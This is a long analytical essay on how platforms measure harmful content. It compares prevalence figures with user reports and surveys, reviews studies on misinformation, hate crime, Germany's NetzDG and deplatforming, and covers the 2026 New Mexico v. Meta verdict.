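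### Why prevalence and user reports disagree

Prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with user reports that the company upheld. Dobi and colleagues take this as a sign that measuring prevalence reveals problems that reports miss. Reports are likely to miss problems because many people never report anything, and those who look for prohibited material don't want it removed. A post that encourages extreme dieting might get thousands of views from people who want it and hardly any reports, while an insult might be seen by few people but reported by its target.

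The weak correlation is good evidence that a company can't substitute one measure for the other, but it doesn't establish which is closer to harm. Someone who reports a post was at least bothered enough to act, whereas someone whose view was sampled may not have noticed the post. Random error in either measure would also weaken the correlation, particularly for rare violations with few reports. Both measures depend on Pinterest's rules, so only evidence from users themselves, such as surveys, could show which is closer to harm.

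### What the percentage omits

A prevalence estimate can depend more on which rules define a violation than on how posts are sampled. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 4.28% of the comments left up in 97 popular Reddit communities in 2020–21 broke norms that most of the communities shared. Facebook had recently reported that about 0.1% of its views were of hate speech. The Reddit figure is about forty times higher, but its norms also cover personal attacks, inflammatory political claims and telling people that they are too sensitive. Park and colleagues also counted every comment equally, however many people read it. Outsiders can use their method to measure prevalence without a company's help when posts are public, but they can't measure exposure without view counts.

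Prevalence does not count posts that come close to breaking a rule. YouTube tries to recommend fewer of the permitted videos it calls borderline, but a fall in views of those videos would not lower its violative view rate. At Pinterest, specialists find that most of the language model's false positives are borderline posts. Figures from a slightly overstrict labeller may therefore reflect what users experience better than figures from one that applies the rule exactly, even though they measure rule-breaking less accurately.

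Prevalence also does not account for severity. In the formula, Y is 1 for both a glimpse of nudity and a video of torture. Meta reports each kind of violation separately, which helps, but the categories are still broad. For example, the prevalence of "violent and graphic content" would fall if views of minor injuries decreased by more than views of killings increased.

The most serious material is often too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose one view in ten million shows the sexual abuse of a child. Finding ten such views would take about 100 million labels with sampling by views alone, and around nine million at the best efficiency that Pinterest achieved. Pinterest's system can process more than a million posts a day, so labelling on this scale may be possible. But a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag roughly 10,000 harmless views for every view that showed abuse,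 and specialists would have to recheck them all. Companies can pool weeks of data or sample high-risk areas more heavily, but for harms this rare they mostly have to investigate individual cases.

Pinterest can use a single sample to break down its estimate by country, by the age of the post or by where on the service people saw it, but none of these breakdowns shows whether a few people see most of the harmful material. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post. This would count people instead of views, but it would treat someone who saw one violating post the same as someone who saw 100.

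### Meta's change of rules in 2025

Early in 2025 YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling and reported that its violative view rate rose slightly as a result. The stricter rules made the service look worse. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, which should have the opposite effect.

Meta lifted restrictions on some speech about topics such as gender and sexual identity and ended its US fact-checking programme, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Meta also cut back its automated searches for incitement, hateful conduct and bullying, relied more on users to report them, and recommended more political content. Searching less raises prevalence because more violations stay up, while narrowing a rule lowers it because some posts that used to be violations are now permitted.

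The effects of a looser rule and weaker enforcement on prevalence can cancel out. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million daily views are of violating posts, a prevalence of 0.1%, and a new rule permits the posts that account for half of those 10,000 views. The company then enforces less, and views of both the newly permitted posts and the posts that still violate the rule double. Prevalence would be 0.2% under the old rule but is still 0.1% under the new one, so the company can truthfully report no change.

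In its figures after January 2025, Meta reported that prevalence had stayed about the same for most kinds of violation and that it had halved its enforcement mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March, according to Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*.

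The prevalence of graphic content changed much more over time. The lower end of Facebook's range rose from 0.06% before the change to 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta has given different reasons for the rises, including its own changes, new labelling procedures and world events. The increase is too large to dismiss, but the published figures don't show how much of it came from weaker enforcement.

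In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of platforms, published a count of its own, *Safety Off*. The center collected nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, from the six months before the change and the six months after. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, classified the comments. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back*.

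The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports. Dividing the counts by those totals gives a different impression of the increase:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.09% | 1.39% |
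| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 0.71% | 0.71% |

The share of comments that were bullying did not change, so their number grew only because there were more comments overall. Threats and hateful comments rose by roughly two-thirds as a share of all comments. The share matters to someone reading the comments, but the number matters to a politician who receives four times as many threats, because additional friendly comments do not make the politician any safer.

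The study can't show that Meta's policy caused the increase, because the researchers had no comparison group that the policy did not affect. The earlier six months included a presidential election, and the later six included the start of a new administration. Meta's decision to recommend more political posts, which is separate from its moderation, may also have brought in more comments and angrier commenters.

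Label errors are another weakness. A manual check found the classifications about 79% accurate, according to Ynet. This figure probably describes only the comments the models flagged, because 79% accuracy across all 7.8 million would mean about 1.6 million errors, some sixteen times the number flagged. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were harmless in both periods, the true counts are lower but the growth is the same. The growth would be wrong only if the error rate differed between the periods, for example because political slang had changed.

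Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", reported by eNCA, is a weak rebuttal. Meta applied the looser definition of hateful conduct for almost all of 2025, so a flat figure during that year is little help in comparing it with 2024. Meta's measure is also an average over views of everything on the service, while the study counted comments aimed at 100 people and did not measure how many users saw them. By Meta's account, users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, so 54,000 more abusive comments over six months could leave the average unchanged to several decimal places.

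The narrower rules are also unlikely to explain the whole increase. They still prohibited explicit calls to murder politicians, and Ynet reports that many of the comments highlighted in the study disappeared from Facebook shortly before its publication. Meta had presumably found that they broke its current rules.

Meta could separate the effects of its rules from those of its enforcement by labelling samples of views from before and after January 2025 under both the old and the new rules. When a rule changes, Pinterest similarly keeps each version and periodically relabels older posts so that the figures remain comparable. A separate estimate for comments on politicians' pages would show whether abuse has increased for the people who receive the most of it.

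## Does less exposure to harmful content mean less harm?

Prevalence measures how much harmful material people see, so a fall in prevalence protects them only if seeing less of that material leaves them better off. The most direct test is to remove the material from the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. In 2020, academics and Meta employees did this with misinformation on Facebook and Instagram.

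### Misinformation and beliefs

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 16,000 users who agreed to take part. The team removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half the users between 24 September and 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for posts that outside fact-checkers rated as misinformation.

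The amount of this material in the feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance for each platform changed measurably. These outcomes included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, trust in the media and political polarisation.

According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the experiment cut the average Facebook participant's daily views of the untrustworthy sources from 5.6 to 2.6, and the average Instagram participant's from 22.9 to 10.6. Both fell by 54% rather than 70%, presumably because people also came across the sources outside their feeds. Facebook users saw about 250 posts a day and Instagram users about 1,050, so the prevalence of these sources, meaning their share of all views, fell from about 2.2% to 1.0% on both platforms. A company would normally report more than halving prevalence in three months as a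 success.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the experiment good science but objects to several conclusions people might draw from it. One objection is that the control group wasn't using everyday Facebook. From about early November, Meta ran 63 emergency measures to reduce the flow of falsehoods to all users, which by one estimate cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by 24%. If a feed would normally have contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the measures left 76, and the experiment removed about 53 of those instead of 70 of the original 100. The difference between the groups was therefore about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, which could have hidden a borderline effect but probably not a large one.

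Rizoiu also points out that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, while people form their political attitudes over decades. But 23% of Facebook accounts received about 80% of the untrustworthy content, and for the most exposed 2.5% it made up at least 14% of everything they saw. Removing it changes a heavy consumer's feed much more, yet the researchers found no effect among participants with high exposure before the experiment, which partly answers Rizoiu's objection. Their estimates for this group are less precise, however, so a moderate effect remains possible.

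Heavy consumers may have kept their views because most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, reviewing research on online misinformation, likewise describe a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. If people follow a page because they already agree with it, hiding the page for three months may do little to change their beliefs.

The definition of an untrustworthy source is a more serious limitation. Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and a source counted as trustworthy unless they had caught it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact when unflagged by fact-checkers as the flagged ones did. That ratio doesn't apply directly to the experiment, which removed everything the penalised sources posted, including unchecked misleading posts.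 But participants in both groups could still see any amount of misinformation from other sources.

The participants were volunteers, who may respond differently from people who don't volunteer, and no analysis can fully correct for this. Some readers will also distrust the study because 12 of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication, but Meta's systems produced all the measurements.

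Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues claim only that such changes are unlikely to have immediate effects on attitudes and beliefs. They say their results offer limited guidance on ending fact-checking, which Meta has since done in the United States, and that exposure to problematic content could rise considerably without it. Their experiment halved a small amount of misinformation, so it can't show what would happen if the amount multiplied.

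Other research supports the short-term result. In related experiments during the same election, researchers changed the order of posts, removed reshared posts or paid people to leave the platforms, and attitudes barely changed (Tech Policy Press, *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*). *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) did not rely on an experiment inside Meta. It combined records of people's online activity with two sets of repeated surveys, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. People who used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more did not become significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

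All these studies test for changes in individual users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses a slower effect. Ranking systems bring some messages more attention, so the people who post learn what spreads, and this gradually changes what everyone sees. An experiment that removes misinformation from a few thousand feeds can't detect this effect, because the audience for a false post stays almost as large and its author has no reason to stop.

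Beliefs are also only a proxy for downstream harm. A false belief about an election can lead someone to threaten a poll worker, for example, and a survey of attitudes may miss that. Research on hate speech in Germany has measured attacks as well as attitudes.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds involved damage to refugee housing, and there were 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks. The study measured the intensity of anti-refugee sentiment online each week by the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). It measured each municipality's exposure by the share of residents who were active on the page. Across 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks, attacks rose most in the most exposed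 places during the weeks with the most posts.

This pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook contributed to the attacks. Towns with many AfD users may have more people willing to attack refugees, and the same news story could provoke both attacks and posts. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined periods when people lost access. Major Facebook outages occurred in about nine of the 111 weeks, and hundreds of local internet failures cut off individual municipalities. During these disruptions, surges in anti-refugee posts no longer coincided with extra attacks in towns with many AfD users. The link was also weaker in weeks when other news, such as the Brexit vote, drew attention away from refugees.

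Outages are useful evidence because they are unrelated to how people in a town feel about refugees. But they block access to everything on Facebook, including the messages and groups people might use to plan an attack. The study therefore gives good reason to think that access to Facebook made attacks more likely, but it can't show that removing only the hateful posts would have had the same effect as an outage.

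An early version of Müller and Schwarz's paper received wide press coverage, including a claim that Facebook drove a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* doubted that the paper could support such bold claims and noted that it had not yet been peer reviewed. An economics journal published the paper in 2021. Müller and Schwarz claim less than the headlines did. They argue that hatred has many sources, and that social media can spread it and push some people into acting on it.

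Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, later found a similar pattern in the United States. They needed a reason for heavy Twitter use that was unrelated to prejudice, so they used the 2007 South by Southwest festival, whose visitors were among Twitter's early adopters and gave some counties a head start on the service. Counties with more Twitter use had a larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the analysis and confirmed a 32% increase in these crimes for each standard deviation of Twitter use. This rules out a calculation error, but the result still depends on the assumption that the festival affected hate crime only through Twitter.

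### Germany's hate-speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a closer test of moderation. It became law in October 2017, and from January 2018 large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content promptly after users reported it. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examined whether attacks on refugees then fell.

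A simple comparison of attacks before and after the law would be misleading, because the refugee crisis was fading anyway. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that the law should have affected strongly with the change in places it should have affected less. The figures here are invented:

| | Attacks before the law | Attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
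| Towns with many AfD users | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Towns with few AfD users | 60 | 42 | −18 |

The method assumes that without the law, attacks would have fallen by 18 in both groups, so it attributes the remaining drop of 12 to the law. This assumption, called parallel trends, can easily be wrong. In the table, attacks fell by 30% in both groups, so a nationwide decline of 30% would have produced these numbers even if the law had no effect.

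The study applied the same idea to all 4,466 municipalities, with a regression that in simplified form is

yᵢₜ = θ(Aᵢ × Postₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + error

where yᵢₜ is a measure of attacks in municipality i in quarter t, Aᵢ is the number of AfD Facebook users per head, and Postₜ is 1 after the law and 0 before. The term γᵢ accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, and δₜ for anything that changed across the whole country in that quarter. What remains, θ, is the extra change in places with more AfD users.

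The data covered 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019. Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that attacks fell by an extra 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD users, or roughly three more users per 10,000 residents. This estimate compares places, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the law prevented nationally.

The 1% may also be too low. It comes from a change of 0.009 in a transformed count of attacks. That change means about 1% when counts are large, because the transformation then behaves like a logarithm, but municipalities averaged only about one attack every seven quarters. The transformed count averaged 0.12 before the law, and 0.009 is 7% to 8% of that. An effect that large would be hard to attribute to milder posts alone, because the toxicity of AfD followers' tweets about refugees fell by only about 5%.

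Several checks support the parallel-trends assumption. Municipalities with many and few AfD Facebook users followed similar trends in the seven quarters before the law and diverged only afterwards. Attacks had peaked in early 2016, so if a fading crisis had produced the result, the gap should have started earlier. Places with many AfD voters, as distinct from AfD Facebook users, saw a relative increase in attacks, so a general calming of right-wing areas is an unlikely explanation. The result also held with plain counts and with the logarithm of attacks per head.

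They then compared Germany with other countries, using a different source of data on violent hate crimes against any group. Because no single country resembled Germany closely enough, they built a "synthetic Germany", an average of 21 countries, weighted to match Germany's hate-crime rate before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, showed no similar gap.

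This estimate is less certain than it looks. Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, although the result holds when Lithuania is excluded. Germany's drop stood out the most among the 22 countries, which gives a p-value of one in 22, or 0.045, the lowest this ranking can produce. With so few countries, that could still be chance. Some other change in Germany at the same time could also have caused the drop.

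The law does not seem to have made people more sympathetic to refugees. In a German survey of the same people in 2016 and 2018, the attitudes of social media users did not improve relative to those of non-users. The same was true among AfD supporters. If the estimates are right, violence fell while attitudes stayed the same. So the fact that attitudes didn't change in the Facebook and Instagram experiment is only weak evidence that moderation doesn't prevent harm.

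Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law made it harder for attackers to find each other and coordinate. They report that the effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. However, they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents, and group attacks were more common than lone ones in that subset, so the proportional effect on group attacks may be no larger. Their explanation is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one.

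### Did the law reduce exposure?

After the law, the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19% among the quarter of Twitter users who had been most toxic. Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured toxicity with Google's Perspective software, which estimates the share of people who would find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion.

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German followers of the AfD with Austrian followers of a similar party, the FPÖ, who write in the same language but whom the law did not cover. In more than 160,000 tweets about migration and religion, the average intensity of hate fell by 6% to 11% in Germany relative to Austria, and the number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, or one fewer per user every three months.

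This comparison also assumes parallel trends, which may not hold. The FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, just before the fines took effect, and this could have changed how its followers wrote about migrants. A bias in the other direction probably makes the law look less effective than it was. Platforms delete a reported post worldwide if it breaks their own rules, so some removals under German pressure probably removed posts for Austrians too.

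Both studies could collect only tweets that were still online, so a fall in hateful tweets could mean Twitter deleted more of them or people wrote fewer. Andres and Slivko favour the second explanation, citing an experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5% of the hateful tweets the researcher reported and 2.1% of those he did not. So few deletions could not explain an 11% fall.

Civil society organisations interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* thought the law had little impact on how common or visible hate speech was, partly because platforms had to act only when a user complained. The organisations saw a great deal of hate speech first-hand, but an 11% decline would be hard to notice without counting.

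None of these studies measured how often people saw hateful posts, so a company can't use them to estimate how many attacks it would prevent by lowering the prevalence of hate speech from, say, 0.1% to 0.05%. The law may have prevented violence by reducing exposure, deterring people from posting or disrupting small groups of organisers, and only the first of these would necessarily lower prevalence.

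Jiménez Durán and colleagues also warn against treating their findings as blanket support for moderation. They didn't measure how much lawful speech the law suppressed. Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an expert index of freedom of expression, although it's unclear whether the law was responsible.

### Removing hate organisations

A platform can also remove the organisers. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), by two Meta researchers, used a difference-in-differences design to study six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. It found that the organisations' audiences afterwards viewed and produced less hateful content on average, though the followers closest to the core members showed signs of a backlash at first.

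This evidence about exposure is unusually direct because it measures what people viewed as well as what they posted. But it covers only behaviour on Facebook, and people who lose a community on one service can look for it on another. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examined this after the social network Parler went offline for more than six weeks in early 2021, following the attack on the US Capitol. The study used panels of 112,705 people and found that rival fringe services such as Gab and Rumble grew and that total activity on fringe social media rose during the shutdown.

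Parler users lost a whole website and had an obvious reason to find another, while the audiences on Facebook lost a few leaders but kept their accounts, friends and groups. The type of community may matter as well. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) studied banned Reddit communities that moved to the rival site Voat and found that conspiracy communities withstood the ban better than others.

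Because of displacement, a company's prevalence figure can improve without a matching fall in the harmful content people see overall. Suppose 1,000 people each see ten hateful posts a day on a platform. If the platform bans their community and 300 of them move to a site where they see 40 a day, daily views fall by 10,000 on the platform but rise by 12,000 elsewhere. The other 700 people are no longer exposed, so whether the ban reduces harm depends on how dangerous the 300 become. The platform would miss the move because it samples only views on its own service, but an outside survey that follows people across services could detect it.

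### Toxic posts and wellbeing

Hostile posts can harm readers by distressing them, even if no violence follows. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment that lowered users' exposure to toxic content on social media. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues' account of the experiment, the users put less effort into engaging with the platforms and became less likely to post toxic content themselves. Toxicity therefore seems to be contagious, so removing one hostile post may prevent others. Less engagement could mean that people were less upset or just less interested, so it is a poor measure of wellbeing.

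Studies that do measure wellbeing have mostly looked at changes in access to a whole service. Andres and Slivko mention two. In one, people who temporarily deactivated their social media reported better wellbeing. The other used Facebook's gradual spread across US universities and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, particularly among those likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

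If unfavourable comparison is an important cause, much of the damage comes from posts that break no rule, such as a friend's holiday photographs, and prevalence does not count those posts. A company could therefore remove every prohibited post without helping these students. It could also help them by changing the feed in ways that do not affect prevalence.

### How the evidence differs by type of harm

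The evidence that lower exposure reduces harm is strongest for hate crime. The outages and the German law changed different things, and attacks fell in both cases. But neither isolates the effect of exposure to hateful posts. A fall in the prevalence of hate speech is therefore encouraging evidence that violence has fallen, but it does not measure violence. That evidence is more convincing if the company has also removed organised groups and knows that their members have not regrouped elsewhere.

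A large drop in exposure to sources known to post misinformation repeatedly did not change beliefs within three months. A company that reports such a drop can't reasonably claim to have made its users better informed. The experiment doesn't justify abandoning moderation either, since it didn't test a large rise in misinformation or the effect on what people post over several years.

None of these studies counted suicides, injuries from self-harm or money lost to scams. Their results are a poor guide to those harms, because exposure leads to them in different ways. A scam only has to deceive someone once, while self-harm posts may do most damage to someone who sees them repeatedly. Lower exposure to scam advertisements would probably save people money, but how much depends on whether the company removes the advertisements that deceive people or the crude ones that most users ignore.

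A large platform could feasibly run experiments on scam prevention. Suppose 1% of users lose money to a scam on the service each year, and a new filter would reduce that by a tenth. A trial would need about 150,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome were hospital admission for self-harm, at a rate of one user in 1,000, detecting the same proportional reduction would take about 1.5 million users in each group. Companies often introduce new safeguards gradually. If they chose at random who received them first, they could compare the groups without delaying anyone's protection longer than usual.

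## User surveys compared with prevalence figures

A company can also look for harm by surveying users about their bad experiences. Prevalence measures exposure, while a survey can measure the experiences that follow, which are a step closer to harm. Meta has used both methods, and the two sets of figures appear to conflict.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of its users worldwide about 22 kinds of problem. It called the list the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) and the questionnaire the BEEF survey. Instagram described the method in internal slides, which became public as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta (Instagram, 2024).

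Each person answered questions about five of the problems, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or had never happened. If someone reported a recent problem, Instagram asked where on the service it happened, how often, which emotions the person felt and how long the feeling lasted.

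Lubin and colleagues list the results for users aged 13 to 15:

| Experience in the past seven days | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds |
|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 21% |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see | 19% |
| Received an unwanted sexual advance | 13% |
| Were bullied | 11% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |
| Saw someone trying to buy or sell drugs | 4% |

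Lubin and colleagues say the last group had been offered drugs, but Instagram asked only whether people had seen anyone trying to buy or sell them.

Meta's prevalence figures for the same harms are far lower. Lubin and colleagues compare the 11% for bullying with Facebook's report that 0.08% of views were of content that broke its bullying rules. For nudity on Instagram, Meta's estimate was 0.06–0.07% of views until late 2025. The survey figures are more than 100 times higher for bullying and nearly 300 times higher for nudity. The bullying comparison mixes Facebook with Instagram and the nudity comparison mixes different years, but neither mismatch could produce a gap that large.

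In the survey, 51.6% of all respondents had experienced at least one of their five problems in the past week. This overall total is less useful because the 22 problems included the app crashing and too many advertisements.

### Why both numbers can be true

Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey figures are shares of people. Suppose 0.05% of views break a rule and a person has 2,000 views a week. If every view carries the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing at least one violation in n views is

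1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The company could truthfully report that 99.95% of views were free of violations, even though 63% of its users saw at least one violation in a given week. Two thousand views a week is realistic, since the average Facebook participant in the 2020 misinformation experiment saw about 1,750. Instagram participants saw about 7,350 a week, and at that rate the chance of seeing at least one violation in a week rises to 97%.

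This removes the apparent contradiction, but the survey figures are lower than the prevalence figure implies. At a prevalence of 0.08%, 80% of people with 2,000 weekly views should see bullying at least once a week. Yet in the BEEF survey, only 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 reported seeing someone bullied, and that was the highest share of any age group.

Some people probably scrolled past bullying without noticing it or had forgotten it by the time they answered. The assumption of independent views is also wrong, because violations cluster. One cruel post attracts several cruel comments, and some people spend far more time than others in places where abuse is common. The table shows the effect of clustering when prevalence is 0.05% and everyone has 2,000 views a week, an average of one violation per person per week.

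| How the violating views are spread | Share of people who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same risk for everyone | 63% |
| In runs of five | 18% |
| All among one person in 20 | 5% |

A survey therefore estimates how many people a problem reaches, which prevalence does not measure. If prevalence stayed flat while the share of users reporting a problem fell, one possible explanation would be that the same number of violating views had become concentrated among fewer people. Those people could be worse off, as in the earlier example of the 500 heavy viewers.

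### What the arithmetic can't explain

Much of what teenagers reported would not count toward prevalence, however often it was viewed. The most common experience in the table was feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, which usually break no rule. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys reported it. The survey's definition of bullying was also broad, and included being insulted, disrespected or left out. For example, teenagers can leave out a classmate without breaking a rule by posting photographs of a party they deliberately didn't invite the classmate to.

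User surveys also cover private messages, which a sample of post views can't include. Of the people who had recently received an unwanted sexual advance, 68.6% said it happened in a direct message or chat, and 93.8% said they didn't know the sender.

Even if Meta could sample private messages, the wording might look harmless. A cousin might ask a 14-year-old how school was today, but the same question is alarming from an adult stranger who has sent it to 50 other children. The platform may also have recommended the child's account to the stranger. In a 2019 internal document, Meta reported that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. Prevalence figures do not measure these recommendations.

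Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who later advised Instagram's well-being team, argued that the gap between user surveys and prevalence figures showed Meta's definitions were flawed. According to afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Bejar said managers who had built careers on lowering prevalence were unreceptive. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called it absurd to suggest a conflict between the measures and said the company acted on both. The measures don't contradict each other, since they count different things, but they compete as targets because a team that has to lower prevalence gets no credit for stopping unwanted messages.

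### Surveys by outsiders

Outsiders can run surveys without a company's data, which is a practical advantage over prevalence figures. The University of Southern California's Neely Center does this for its social media index, using questions that companies had used and asking about each service separately. The same definitions therefore apply to every service, which is not true of companies' prevalence figures.

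Lubin and colleagues, one of whom works at the Neely Center, report that the center's results agree with other evidence. Users of X often encountered harmful content, as nonprofit organisations had also found. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, produced a disproportionate number of negative experiences, which matched internal and external analyses. This agreement suggests that the index can identify services where bad experiences are common, but not how much injury they cause.

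Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) also covers several services, and Pew publishes the questions, responses and methods, so critics can check whether a question was leading. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that Meta generally doesn't share its survey results, so outsiders usually learn of them only through leaks and lawsuits.

### New Mexico v. Meta

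New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the state targeted Meta's own conduct. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that Meta had designed its services in ways that exposed children to sexual exploitation and harmed their mental health, and that it had publicly described the services as safe despite internal warnings.

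A jury heard the consumer protection claims in February and March 2026. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received. In closing arguments, the state's lawyer Linda Singer said that Meta's algorithms had recommended harmful content to teenagers and that the company had failed to enforce its minimum age of 13. She also said it had not disclosed internal research finding that one in three teenagers experienced "problematic use", meaning use they struggled to control. *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singer asked for more than $2 billion, the maximum penalty of $5,000 on each of two counts for an estimated 208,700 users under 18.

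Meta replied that it had worked rigorously to keep abuse off its services and had been honest about those efforts. It acknowledged that some harmful posts got through, and accused the state of picking evidence selectively and running a shoddy investigation.

Meta has also criticised the BEEF survey. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, and Stone stressed that the 19% figure for unwanted nudity came from users' answers, not from a review of posts, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Stone also objected that the sample was worldwide and that the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance, according to afridaynews.

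The 13% figure for unwanted advances comes from a worldwide sample, which is a good reason not to apply it to New Mexico's teenagers. The missing definition makes the figure harder to interpret, but it matters less because only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted. A reviewer would have to guess even with a precise definition. A review of posts would also have missed most of the advances, which arrived in private messages.

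TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026, after one day of deliberation, the jury found Meta liable and ordered it to pay $375 million. The sum is $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Jurors were instructed to count people under 18 who used the services because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had, so the 75,000 is not a count of injured children.

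Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's remaining claim without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, which brought the total to $942 million. For five years in New Mexico, Meta must also limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, and change its reports to police, among other requirements.

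Biedscheid also found the reports in which Meta publishes prevalence "insufficient to disclose" to the public the risks to young users, or to correct Meta's misrepresentations, partly because few people would find them. The home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section that holds the reports, people using the app had to go through several menus, and new users saw no link when they signed up.

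The other problem was that the reports measure Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems", according to expert testimony by Nathaniel Lubin, lead author of the court-monitoring proposal. He said teenagers could not learn from the reports how common it was to have experiences involving suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

Lubin's description fits removal counts better than prevalence, which can also include violations that Meta's enforcement systems missed. His conclusion is still right for other reasons. Meta's published figures average over users of all ages, are based on Meta's own rules and leave out private contact, so a 14-year-old can't use them to judge the chance of an unwanted advance. Lubin was behind both the finding and the proposal's criticism of prevalence, so neither independently supports the other.

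The judgment changes the air pollution comparison that Facebook once used to justify prevalence. At trial, Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not order it to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. On this view, prevalence measures faults in the product rather than the harms that count as pollution.

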